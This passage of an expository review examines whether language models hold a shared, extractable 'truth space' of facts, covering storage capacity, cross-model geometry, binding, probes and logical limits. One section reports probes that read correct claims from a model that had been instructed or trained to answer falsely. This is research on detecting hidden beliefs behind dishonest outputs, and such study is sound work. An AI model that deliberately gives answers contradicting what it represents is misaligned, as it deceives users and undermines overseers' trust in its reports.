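Gemini-3-Pro recalled rare facts less often than common ones, even when it had encoded them. It had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited pages. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% from the least visited pages and 84.6% from the most visited.

The wording of the questions made no significant difference in any of the 104 comparisons. This supports the second premise, at least for facts from Wikipedia, which often appear elsewhere in other words. The amount of original context in the question and the question's direction do matter. A truth space built by asking a model short questions would therefore miss many facts that the weights contain, and a probe on the states from those questions might miss them too.

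### How many facts the weights can hold

Whichever way a model stores its facts, it needs enough parameters. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose a model has W parameters of b bits each. It then has at most 2^(bW) possible settings. If each of K subjects can have any of V answers, there are V^K possible sets of facts. To be able to store any of them, the model needs at least as many settings as there are sets, so

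2^(bW) ≥ V^K, which means bW ≥ K log₂ V

Storing which of 200 possible capitals belongs to each of 200 countries takes at least 200 × 7.64, or about 1,530, bits. The paper also constructs feed-forward networks that store facts by lookup, using middle-layer vectors from Qwen3-0.6B as keys. For F facts, the size of these networks grows in proportion to F log F, the same rate as the minimum. Lookup is therefore an efficient way to store arbitrary facts, but this doesn't prove that trained models use it.

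Experiments can estimate how close trained models come to the limit. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a later part of the series that used the biographies, estimates that they store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter is rounded to 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than the paper estimates English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, some trained on random data.

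Morris and colleagues measured pure memorization, since random data contain nothing to understand, while the 2-bit figure is for facts that a model can use to answer questions. Usable facts plausibly take more room.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much more pessimistic estimate from Lu and colleagues. They calculated in 2024 that a model would need about 1 trillion parameters to memorize all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, after 100 passes through it. At 2 bits per parameter, such a model could hold over 140 times as much as the 7-billion-parameter model. Either Wikidata contains far more than Wikipedia and textbooks by this measure, or the models that Lu and colleagues studied stored facts much less efficiently.

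The counting argument also applies to a truth space, if we count the numbers in its vectors and its reader instead of the model's parameters. Geometry can save space where facts follow a pattern, as the months do, because a few numbers then determine many distances. No such pattern determines that Australia's capital is Canberra and not Sydney. Storing a fact like that takes bits, whether they go in the vector for Australia or in a matrix that looks up its capital.

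## Whether different models share one geometry

A store of facts taken from one model would be much more useful if other models could use it. According to the fifth premise they could, because different models arrange concepts, relations and facts in the same way. Their coordinates differ, since training starts from random weights. The direction that separates cities from animals need not be the same list of numbers in two models, and the lists may differ in length. But the arrangement could still be the same, with the same things lying close together in each model.

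### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that different models share a geometry, and that their geometries become more alike as the models improve. They propose that networks trained on different data and tasks, whether on images or text, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are different shadows of the same things, and a good enough model of either should recover the things themselves.

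Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this:

- Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose models have fewer options.
- If a best representation exists, larger models are more likely to find it.
- Networks tend to find simple solutions, and larger networks may do so more strongly.

They also derive convergence in an idealized world:

1. The world is a series of events, and each event has exactly one picture and one sentence.
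2. One model sees only the pictures and learns which ones tend to occur close together in time. For a common type of training, the best solution makes the dot product of two pictures' vectors equal, up to a constant, to log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))], where P(a, b) is the probability that pictures a and b occur near each other.
3. A second model learns the same thing from the sentences.
4. Pictures and sentences correspond one to one, so these probabilities are the same for both. The two models therefore end up with the same dot products, up to a constant.

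Real pictures and sentences don't contain exactly the same information. Huh and colleagues give the example "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to show in a picture. "Paris is the capital of France" is also hard to show. Huh and colleagues suggest that two models can agree only to the extent that their inputs share information. They found that language models agreed better with vision models when the captions were longer and more detailed.

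### Measuring agreement

Suppose two models place six words like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Rome | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| cat | (5, 0) | (0, 30) |
| dog | (6, 0) | (0, 32) |
| violin | (20, 0) | (0, 10) |
| piano | (21, 0) | (0, 12) |

The coordinates are different, but every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models. Huh and colleagues use a mutual nearest-neighbour score, the share of an item's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both models, averaged over all items. The score here is 1 for k = 1 but only 0.5 for k = 2, because each word's second-nearest neighbour differs between the models. For Paris, it is "cat" in model A and "violin" in model B.

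Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, takes all the distances into account. A researcher takes the dot product of every pair of items in each model, subtracts the averages, and computes the cosine between the two tables. Rotating or enlarging a whole space doesn't change the score, but rearranging its parts does. In the example, CKA is only 0.003, because the animals are near the cities in model A and far from them in model B.

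Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models on Wikipedia images and their captions. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the nearest-neighbour score reached only 0.16. This score means that a language model and a vision model shared, on average, 1.6 of the ten nearest neighbours of each image–caption pair. With 1,024 pairs, chance would give about 0.1. They leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference.

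### Scores that rise by themselves

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that some of these scores increase with model size even if the models share nothing. One cause is the number of dimensions. For two unrelated representations of n items, the expected CKA is

√(d_A d_B) / (n − 1)

where d_A and d_B are the numbers of dimensions that the two representations effectively use. With 1,024 items and 100 effective dimensions each, CKA is about 0.10 by chance. With 400 it is 0.39. Another cause is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their best match is higher by luck.

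Gröger and colleagues correct for both. They shuffle the captions many times so they no longer match their images, and rerun the whole comparison each time, including the search for the best layers. They then take τ, the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, and rescale the original score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the nearest-neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on distances or the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and present it as a refinement of Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, not a refutation.

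*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison mixes up two differences. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore uses a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the shortest set of links that connects all the items. After the correction, the overlap between two models' links also tended to grow with ability, but this weakened when the links had to have similar lengths.

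However, this measure is less global than it looks, because the shortest set of links always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the six-word example, the two models share three of their five links, and those are the three pairs of nearest neighbours. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that such links made up about 88% of the links shared between real vision and language models.

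Shi and colleagues still think global convergence is an open question, because the correction can hide a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correlation between model size and the best CKA score over all layers was 0.68 before the correction and −0.85 after it. When they compared fixed layers instead, the correction didn't change the sign of the trend in any of the four families they tested. But it is hard to trust any of these trends, because normalizing the middle-layer states differently changed the correlation for the BLOOMZ models from 0.70 to −1.00.

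### Coarse and fine agreement

Nearest-neighbour scores also depend on the number of items compared. Shi and colleagues report that *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found much lower scores between vision and language models on larger collections. Shi and colleagues saw the same in their own test, where the median score for ten neighbours fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as they increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384.

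This is partly because the test gets harder. In a set of 256 images, the ten nearest neighbours of a photo of a dog on a beach may include any picture of a dog. A set of 16,384 may contain ten other dogs on beaches, so the models have to agree on much finer distinctions. The score remained nearly stable when Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of images. With ten neighbours, the agreement expected by chance also falls as the set grows. The measured agreement fell more slowly, so it went from 2.3 to 14 times chance, although the models shared fewer than one in a hundred of their nearest neighbours in the set of 16,384.

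A truth space needs models to agree on fine distinctions. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Rome is the capital of France" would be close neighbours in almost any collection of sentences, so models that agree only on broad topics could easily confuse them. Comparing vision models with language models may be an unfairly hard test, though. For pairs of 410-million-parameter Pythia language models trained from different random starts, the score hardly changed with the number of items.

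Different distances also don't necessarily make a store unreadable. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to compress data and reconstruct it. Without something like a penalty on large weights, none of 500 pairs of runs ended up with matching distances, even with unlimited data. Yet in theory, multiplying one run's states by a single matrix turns them into the other's. For a truth space, whether someone can find a translation that preserves the facts therefore matters more than whether the distances match.

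### Translation without paired examples

Relative representations avoid translating coordinates between models. They describe each text by how similar it is to a fixed set of other texts, called anchors. If two models agree on the similarities, they give the text the same description. Huh and colleagues report that Moschella and colleagues used this method in 2022 to connect an encoder trained in one language to a decoder trained in another, without training a layer in between. The method requires both models to process matching anchors.

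Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, managed without any matching texts. Their method, vec2vec, translates between embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, usually for search. It's a bit like aligning two maps of a coastline with no place names. If the coastline is irregular enough, only one alignment fits. They train a translator to meet four conditions:

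- Converting a vector into the shared space and back into its own model's space returns the original.
- Translating it into the other model's space and back also returns the original.
- Dot products between texts are the same before and after translation.
- A second network, trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, cannot tell them apart.

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million short passages from one model and a million different ones from the other. They then translated vectors for new passages and looked for the nearest of 8,192 real vectors in the target model. Between models built on different base networks, this was the right passage 82% to 100% of the time. Without translation, it was essentially never right. (Three of the five text models were built on the same base network, BERT, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without any translation,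 so those pairs are weak evidence.)

This is the strongest practical evidence for a shared geometry, because the method had nothing to work with except the arrangement of the vectors. But it has several limits:

- On medical records, between models with different base networks, the right record came first only 1% to 60% of the time.
- Translation to and from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, ranged from 0% to 72%.
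- In one test with only 10,000 vectors from the source model, accuracy was 1%. With 50,000 it was 81%.
- Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and selected the best result.

The reported cosine similarities between translated vectors and the right ones range from 0.74 to 0.92, but they are little guide to accuracy. For one pair of models, the cosine was 0.83 on ordinary passages and 0.82 on medical records, while accuracy fell from 84% to 1%. A baseline that matched passages almost at random also had a cosine of 0.83.

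Embedding models are also an imperfect test of the hypothesis. Developers train them to place texts with similar meanings close together, so we should expect some agreement about similarity. Most of the 8,192 passages were presumably about different things, so a translator could find the right one without preserving exactly what it claimed. A harder test would add a copy of each passage with one fact changed, such as "Rome" for "Paris", and check whether the translation still matched the original rather than the altered copy.

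Vec2vec solves a harder problem than necessary because it works without paired data. Someone who wants to move a truth space between two models can usually run the same sentences through both and fit a translation to the pairs.

### How context moves a concept

A concept's hidden state also changes with the text around it. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, asked whether models share these changes too. They used 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and no chat training. They gave each model about 1,000 English words, placing each word in a neutral sentence, such as "Thinking of the following concept: hammer", and in five others that each emphasized one aspect of the concept, such as its sensory properties. A word's displacement is the difference between its hidden state in the neutral sentence and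 its hidden state in one of the others.

The most important direction explained only 7% to 15% of the variation between displacements, so no single vector describes what a context does. Concrete words moved in more uniform directions than abstract ones, and words close in meaning to many others moved less.

To test whether models share this pattern, Hu and colleagues used one model to predict displacements in another. Suppose "hammer" moves much like "saw" and "axe" in Qwen2.5-7B. The prediction for "hammer" in Llama 3.1 8B is then mainly a weighted average of how "saw" and "axe" move in Llama. Only the weights in this average come from Qwen, so the two models don't need the same coordinates. For words left out of the average, the predictions were much more accurate than the baselines in Llama, Ministral and Gemma, for both the size and the direction of the displacement. When Hu and colleagues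 shuffled the averaging weights, the predictions were no better than chance.

The arrangement of the concepts themselves was also similar for most pairs of models, with a CKA above 0.7 at matching depths. Hu and colleagues used a version of CKA whose expected value is zero for unrelated representations, so the number of dimensions doesn't explain these scores.

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam, had displacements that agreed more with those of Qwen2.5-32B (a correlation of 0.78). Model size was a weaker predictor. This fits the idea that capable models converge, but five of the models compared were smaller Qwen2.5 models, which probably learned from much the same text as Qwen2.5-32B. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate capability from the quality of the training data.

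The way context changes a concept seems to carry over between models to some extent, which is encouraging for a truth space. But a truth space that stored "hammer" as one fixed point would leave out those changes.

### Shared text as the simpler explanation

Language models may have similar geometries because they were trained on many of the same web pages. Much of the geometry follows from how often words occur together, so two models trained on similar text should develop similar geometries, even if neither has learned anything about the world beyond that text.

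Hu and colleagues reply with two controls. Models agreed much less with each other when the words of the context sentences were scrambled, and they agreed much less with word2vec and GloVe, a similar method, than with each other. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that models share more than surface statistics. The controls do show that the agreement goes beyond what those two methods capture, but a language model learns far more from its training text than word2vec does, including how whole sentences work, and two models could learn all of it from the same text.

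Comparing language models with vision models answers the objection better, because many vision models learn from images without any text. Huh and colleagues also compared how colours occur together in photographs with how colour words occur together in text. Both gave roughly the same layout, which resembles how people perceive colours. Neither layout was derived from the other, so the likely common cause is the world, including what people choose to photograph and write about.

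However, the agreement across images and text is weak, and the strong agreement is between language models, where shared text could explain it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the inputs used for the comparison also affect how similar two models look. Researchers could separate the effects of shared text and shared events by training the models in each pair on different newspapers. Some pairs would be trained on separate reports of the same events, and others on reports of different events. If the same-event pairs agreed more, with vocabulary and writing style held constant, the events themselves would be contributing to the shared geometry.

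The cause of the agreement between models matters a great deal for the claim that agreement is a sign of truth, but it hardly matters to someone who only wants to move a store from one model to another.

### Agreeing on mistakes

If two models learn from texts that pair Australia with Sydney, both may place Sydney where the capital should be, and their geometries will match even though both are wrong. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time and otherwise pick one of ten wrong answers at random. If their errors are independent, they are both right in 81% of cases and give the same wrong answer in 0.1%, so an answer they agree on is almost certainly right. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree, and their shared answer is right only 90% of the time.

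Huh and colleagues expect false statements to become less common with scale if larger models converge on an accurate model of reality. They add that the training data must be diverse and lose little information about the world. Where a misconception is widespread, the text doesn't meet this requirement, and more text of the same kind wouldn't correct the misconception.

It can also be unclear what a shared geometry represents. Suppose two models have the same direction linking Paris to France, Rome to Italy and Sydney to Australia. It might represent "capital of", with a mistake about Australia, or "best-known city of", with no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures of the kind used to support the Platonic hypothesis can't solve it, and suggests studying how models use their representations in tasks.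 For example, researchers could test whether steering along the direction changes a model's answer about a country's seat of government or about its most famous city.

### What a shared geometry would allow

If different language models share enough geometry, a space from one model can work in another, perhaps after a simple translation. The evidence makes this plausible for the broad meaning of texts and for common English words. None of these studies tested it on a large set of facts where the wrong answers are close neighbours of the right ones.

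Even a perfect translation between models' vector spaces would not make the shared space independent of wording. Zhou found that Qwen, Gemma and Llama models all track the order in which a prompt mentions its facts, so different models can converge on features of form as well as content. Translated vectors can also keep many details of a text. Jha and colleagues used them to recover information, including names and dates, from as many as 80% of a small set of company emails.

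The idealized derivation by Huh and colleagues doesn't help with wording or truth, because it assumes that each event has exactly one sentence and that every sentence reports an event that happened. It therefore includes no paraphrases for the models to represent alike, and no false sentences.

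## What a truth space would have to contain

A geometry that many models share could still lack something needed to represent facts. One way to find out what is needed is to look for things that a store of facts must represent differently.

| A store needs | Otherwise it confuses |
|---|---|
| Identity | Paris in France with Paris in Texas |
| Roles | "Alice loves Bob" with "Bob loves Alice" |
| Logical words | "Every student passed" with "No student passed" |
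| Time, place and context | "Obama is president" in 2010 with the same sentence in 2020 |
| Degrees of belief | a fair coin toss with a certainty |
| Sources | "The drug works" with "The manufacturer claims that the drug works" |
| Rules | a sum that nobody has listed with a false one |

### Which thing a fact is about

Names are poor labels for the entries. "Paris" names at least two cities, and "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", the names in Frege's puzzle, both name Venus. So the store needs an entry for each thing, with names attached. To record the astronomers' discovery that Hesperus is Phosphorus, it also needs two entries joined by a link that means "same thing".

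Closeness can't replace that link. Identical twins may be alike in almost every recorded respect and still be two people. Also, if A is B and B is C, then A is C. But A can be close to B, and B close to C, without A being close to C.

Models seem to track identity within a short text. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, found that different mentions of a person share the same "binding vector", which connects the person to what the text says about them. The evidence is less encouraging for facts learned in training. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that edits to facts in a model's weights seem to depend more on words than on concepts, with "cheese" and "fromage" handled quite separately.

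### Who does what to whom

Suppose Alice is (1, 0, 0), "loves" is (0, 1, 0) and Bob is (0, 0, 1). Adding the three vectors gives (1, 1, 1) for both "Alice loves Bob" and "Bob loves Alice", because order makes no difference to a sum.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990. Each role gets a vector too, and one multiplies every number in a person's vector by every number in the vector for their role. The result is a table called a tensor product, and the tables for all the roles add up to the fact. With Alice = (1, 0), Bob = (0, 1), lover = (1, 0) and loved = (0, 1), the two facts now differ:

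| | "Alice loves Bob": lover | loved | "Bob loves Alice": lover | loved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second number | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the table by the lover vector returns the table's first column, which identifies the lover as Alice (1, 0) in the first fact and Bob (0, 1) in the second. With longer vectors, this method is exact if the role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. But the tables get large. With ten roles and vectors of 4,096 numbers, each table has 40,960 numbers.

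However, when tensor products for several facts are added together, the total doesn't show which parts belong to the same fact. Adding "Carol loves Dave" to "Alice loves Bob" gives the same total as adding "Alice loves Dave" to "Carol loves Bob". The store must also keep this information, for example by using a separate table for each fact.

Models use something like these marks. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds a label, or binding ID, to each state:

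state at "Alice" = f(Alice) + b(0), state at "France" = g(France) + c(0)

state at "Bob" = f(Bob) + b(1), state at "Thailand" = g(Thailand) + c(1)

Here f and g give the vectors for the words themselves, and the number in brackets is the index of the word's pair. In LLaMA 30B, Feng and Steinhardt swapped c(0) and c(1). After this swap the model should place Alice in Bangkok, and its accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the labels of both the people and the countries should restore the original pairs, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

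The labels also carry over between tasks to some extent. With three pairs, accuracy was 88% with labels from the same task, 71% with labels from texts about coloured shapes, and 47% with labels from biographies, compared with 33% for guessing. Swaps worked better in larger models, but the mechanism was different in one question-answering task.

These labels resemble the order-of-mention addresses that Zhou found. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that retrieving an item by its position works well near the beginning or end of a context but poorly in the middle, where the models rely more on two other mechanisms. One finds the answer through the item paired with it, and the other uses a direct pointer to the answer.

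Additive labels only work while the tokens stay separate. Adding up the four states above to get a single vector for the passage would give the same result if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France, because the sum would contain the same four words and the same four labels.

### Reading claims from hidden states

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt used binding to turn hidden states into a list of claims such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). Their *propositional probes* work in three steps:

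1. Linear probes look for names, countries, jobs and foods at each token.
2. A binding score measures how well the labels of two tokens match.
3. Each country, job or food goes to the name with the highest score.

The second step requires knowing which directions contain the labels. To find them, Feng and colleagues removed the difference between the labels in a text about two people, so the model could only guess who lived where. Then they pushed the state at a name by x and the state at a country by y, and measured the average probability of the right answer, F(x, y). If the two pushes restore binding only in combination,

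F(x, y) ≈ ½ + xᵀHy

and the matrix H is the derivative of F with respect to both x and y. Its 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, were enough to swap which person went with which country.

The model was Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations of those stories. The score is the number of claims in both the probe's list and the correct list, divided by the number in either. For example, if the correct list has six claims and the probe's list has five of them plus one wrong claim, the score is 5/7, or 0.71.

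| Test | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| English stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| English stories, after the instruction "Always answer the opposite." | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations, after training the model to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

This is good evidence that hidden states can contain whole claims in a form that survives rewording, translation and dishonest answers. But the probes still often make mistakes on long lists of claims. They got all six claims right for 55% of the English stories and 26% of the Spanish ones.

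The probes also identify a relation only by the type of answer, so any country bound to Greg is recorded as the place where he lives, even if the text says he was born there or hates it. The binding score is symmetric, so for "Alice loves Bob" it could show at most that Alice and Bob are linked, not who loves whom. Feng and colleagues leave such roles to future work. The models probably represent them somehow, since Wu and colleagues found that Llama's states reflect who sold a cake to whom.

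All these facts come from the prompt, so the binding labels are not evidence of how a model stores the capital of France in its weights.

### "Not", "and" and "every"

Distance is symmetric, but implication often isn't. Every dog is an animal and not every animal is a dog, yet the distance between "dog" and "animal" is the same in both directions. A truth space could represent the implication by placing a region for dogs inside a region for animals, but it would then contain regions as well as distances.

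Averaging the vectors for two claims doesn't work for "and". Suppose a linear readout counts positive scores as true and gives "Paris is in France" a score of 3 and "Rome is in Spain" a score of −1. If the vector for the two claims joined by "and" were the average of their vectors, its score would be 1 and the false conjunction would count as true. Taking the smaller score gives the right result but isn't a linear operation.

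A truth space would also have to record the order of quantifiers such as "every" and "some". Suppose the only students are Ann, who read only *Emma*, and Ben, who read only *Dracula*. Then "every student read some book" is true, but "there is some book that every student read" is false, even though both claims involve the same students, books and relation. For universal claims, the space would also have to record whether its lists are complete. Otherwise, the absence of *Ulysses* from a list of the books each student read doesn't show that no student read it.

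Models handle some of this. The general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues works for "not" and for simple sentences with "and" or "or". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, add that Marks and Tegmark's probes worked better at later layers for more logically complex sentences, as one would expect if the model evaluates the parts before the whole. But these studies mostly used claims about particular things, so they provide little evidence about quantifiers. They also concern sentences the model has just processed. A store would need both the parts and the operations that combine them.

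### Time, place and context

Adding dates to a statement that is true only for a time can make it permanently true. For example, "Obama is president" becomes "Obama was US president from 2009 to 2017." A statement can also specify a place or a fictional setting, and the tensor-product scheme represents each as another role.

The store also needs to record when someone held a belief, which may differ from the time the belief is about. Chalmers recommends a format from the philosopher David Lewis, in which an entry gives the degree of belief, when it was held, a sentence, and the context in which the sentence expresses the proposition.

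It is less clear that models keep an up-to-date record when things change. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) tested two older models, BART and T5, by probing for the final contents of beakers in the states at the tokens that describe the initial contents. Their encoders allow the states at early tokens to reflect later text, which is impossible in a model that processes text from left to right.

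*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested such a model, Llama-3.1-70B, on texts about seven boxes whose contents change. The probes found no consistent record of all the boxes at the final token. The model might instead work out the contents of one box when asked about it. If so, there would be no complete current state to extract, even if the model could answer a question about any box.

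### Degrees of belief

If a store gives each claim a probability, it also has to represent how the claims are related. When two claims each have a probability of 0.5, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, depending on how they are related. Specifying the probability of every combination of n claims takes up to 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, which is over a million for 20 claims. A practical store would have to record which claims depend on each other and treat the rest as independent.

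Hidden states can represent probabilities about the process that produces a text. Suppose a writer is either cheerful or gloomy, and a reader wants to infer the mood from the words. After each word, the reader's *belief state*, the probability of each mood, changes as follows:

new belief in mood j ∝ P(word | j) × Σᵢ (old belief in i) × P(i → j)

If the mood persists from one word to the next with a probability of 0.9, a belief state of (0.8, 0.2) becomes (0.74, 0.26) before the next word appears. If that word is "sun", which is twice as likely in a cheerful mood, the belief state then becomes (0.85, 0.15).

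Shai and colleagues showed in 2024 that small transformers trained on artificial sequences of this kind learn to compute the belief state, and that a linear readout can recover it from their hidden states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested whether this also happens in text closer to English. He had Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short texts while steering it along one of eight unrelated directions at a time, arranged in a ring. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to a neighbouring one. He then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the texts, with no information about the directions.

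Jerpelea calculated the belief state of an ideal observer who knows the ring and how each direction affects Gemma's words. A linear probe on the new model explained 49% of the variation in that belief state. The probe identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing.

Much of this comes from using recent words to recognize the current direction. A second model, trained on texts in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, explained 41% on the ring texts without having learned the ring. The two models did equally well on the part of each text before the first change, where knowing the ring doesn't help. This supports Jerpelea's view that the first model had learned how the directions follow each other. He didn't change the belief states in the model, so it's unknown whether they affect its predictions.

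In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave an existing model, Llama-3.2-1B, lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions matched the distribution. Its hidden states lay on one curve as the mean varied and on another as the spread varied. When the mean suddenly changed from 300 to 700, the model's predictions soon centred on the new mean but stayed too spread out for about 300 tokens.

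That temporary spread looks like real uncertainty about which process was now producing the numbers. But most of the spread in the predictions reflects variation in the numbers themselves. Someone who has seen 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100 can estimate their mean with a standard error of about 10, even though the next number is still hard to predict.

These belief states are about the source of a text, while a truth space would have to contain a degree of confidence in claims such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia." Truth directions give each claim a score, but an AUC only measures how well the scores rank true claims above false ones. A score of 0.7 is a useful degree of belief if about 70% of the claims with that score are true, which requires a separate test.

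### Vague and disputed claims

Many claims have no sharp boundary between true and false. Orange shades into red, and it's unclear how long a river must be to count as long. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometry that suits such cases. Its dimensions are qualities such as hue, brightness and temperature, and a natural property like "red" is a convex region, meaning every point between two red points is also red.

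Prototypes lead to such regions. Suppose p is the most typical red, q is the most typical orange, and a colour x counts as red if it is closer to p than to q:

|x − p|² < |x − q|², which simplifies to 2x·(q − p) < |q|² − |p|²

The second form describes everything on one side of a flat boundary. With more colours, the red region is what remains after several such cuts, and it is always convex. Points near the boundary are borderline cases, and points near p are typical ones. Someone can learn the region by averaging a few examples, and "scarlet" can imply "red" because the scarlet region lies inside the red one.

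Convexity also has an advantage over angles, because a convex region stays convex under the invertible matrices that can change angles without affecting a model's outputs. However, finding a convex region isn't always informative. At the last layer, the states for which "red" is the most likely next token form a convex region by construction, because for each other token, a flat boundary separates the states where "red" scores higher from those where it scores lower.

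The theory leaves out much of what is needed to represent facts. "Not red" and "red or green" are usually not convex regions. Regions also don't distinguish who loves whom, and Canberra's location among cities doesn't make it a capital. The theory best suits properties that vary gradually, and the evidence for geometry in language models is also strongest for those properties.

Researchers can't test a truth probe on disputed claims, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's examples "humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", because there is no agreed answer to compare its output with. For these claims, the store could record who holds which view and on what grounds instead of a truth value. "Most economists in this survey agreed" can be true whoever is right about the economics.

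Sources also matter for settled facts. If ten newspapers repeat one agency's report, the store should count the ten articles as one piece of evidence. If the agency withdraws the report, the store should drop every claim that depends on it. None of the experiments discussed here found a record of where a model learned a fact. Predicting text doesn't require such a record, except where the text names its source.

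### Rules, and what no store can list

No finite list can contain the sum of every pair of integers, because there are infinitely many pairs. Even the non-negative integers below ten billion make 10²⁰ ordered pairs. Likewise, Chalmers notes that anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so a full list of a system's beliefs may be infinite.

Geometry can express some rules. If the vector for each integer n is n steps along a line, the vectors for 2 and 3 add up to the vector for 5. But a vector stored with a limited number of bits has only finitely many possible values, so it can't represent every integer separately. Adding digit by digit and carrying works for integers of any length, given enough time and paper. The store therefore needs rules and something to execute them. Models clearly can compute things they never memorized. For example, they could do arithmetic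 on months by rotating around the circle of months, but the layers have to perform the rotation.

Rules have a limit of their own. Consider all the sentences about the natural numbers that one can build from addition, multiplication, equality, "not", "and", "every number" and "some number". Results by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alfred Tarski from the 1930s imply that no computable readout lists exactly the true ones. One proof goes as follows:

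1. Suppose a program lists every true sentence and no false ones.
2. For any sentence S, either S or "not S" is true, so one of them eventually appears. By waiting, we can find out whether S is true.
3. For every computer program, there is a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly if the program eventually stops. (This uses Gödel's method of encoding computations as numbers.)
4. We could therefore always find out whether a program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

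Gödel proved that any consistent, computable set of axioms strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some sentence that it can neither prove nor refute. Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the code numbers of arithmetic's true sentences. If a program can list a set of sentences, some formula picks out exactly their code numbers, so Tarski's theorem also implies that no program can list exactly the true sentences of arithmetic.

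"Computable" is essential here. A single number with infinitely many digits could encode every truth of arithmetic, so a geometry could in a sense contain them all, but no program could calculate those digits.

The limit rules out only a complete truth space. A store could still contain everything in an encyclopedia, a rule for every sum and as many theorems as anyone can prove. If we leave out multiplication, a program can decide every sentence of arithmetic, as Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929. With multiplication, any computable store, including a mathematics library, must either omit some truths or include some falsehoods.

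### Why the contents would be beliefs

Two worlds could produce exactly the same training text even if the Milky Way had an even number of stars in one and an odd number in the other. If training used the same random numbers in both worlds, it would give the same weights. Any readout that answers "even" or "odd" would then give the same answer in both, so it would be wrong in one of them. The same applies to every fact that leaves no trace in the text. The text can also be misleading, as with common myths.

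A space learned from text can represent claims as true, but nothing inside it guarantees that they are, so it is at best a space of beliefs. Many of those beliefs could be true and well supported, and so count as knowledge, but checking them requires evidence from outside the space.

What a belief is about may depend on the outside world. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but isn't H₂O. The word "water" refers to that liquid there and to H₂O here, even when the speakers are internally alike. Chalmers suggests that interpreters could either include facts about the environment or use a description such as "the clear liquid around here". Anyone building a truth space would have the same choice, since copying a vector for "water" doesn't copy the vector's connection to the liquid.

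"At best" is a real qualification, because not every readout that sorts true statements from false ones has found a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, which a representation can meet to different degrees:

- *Accuracy:* it is mostly right about questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
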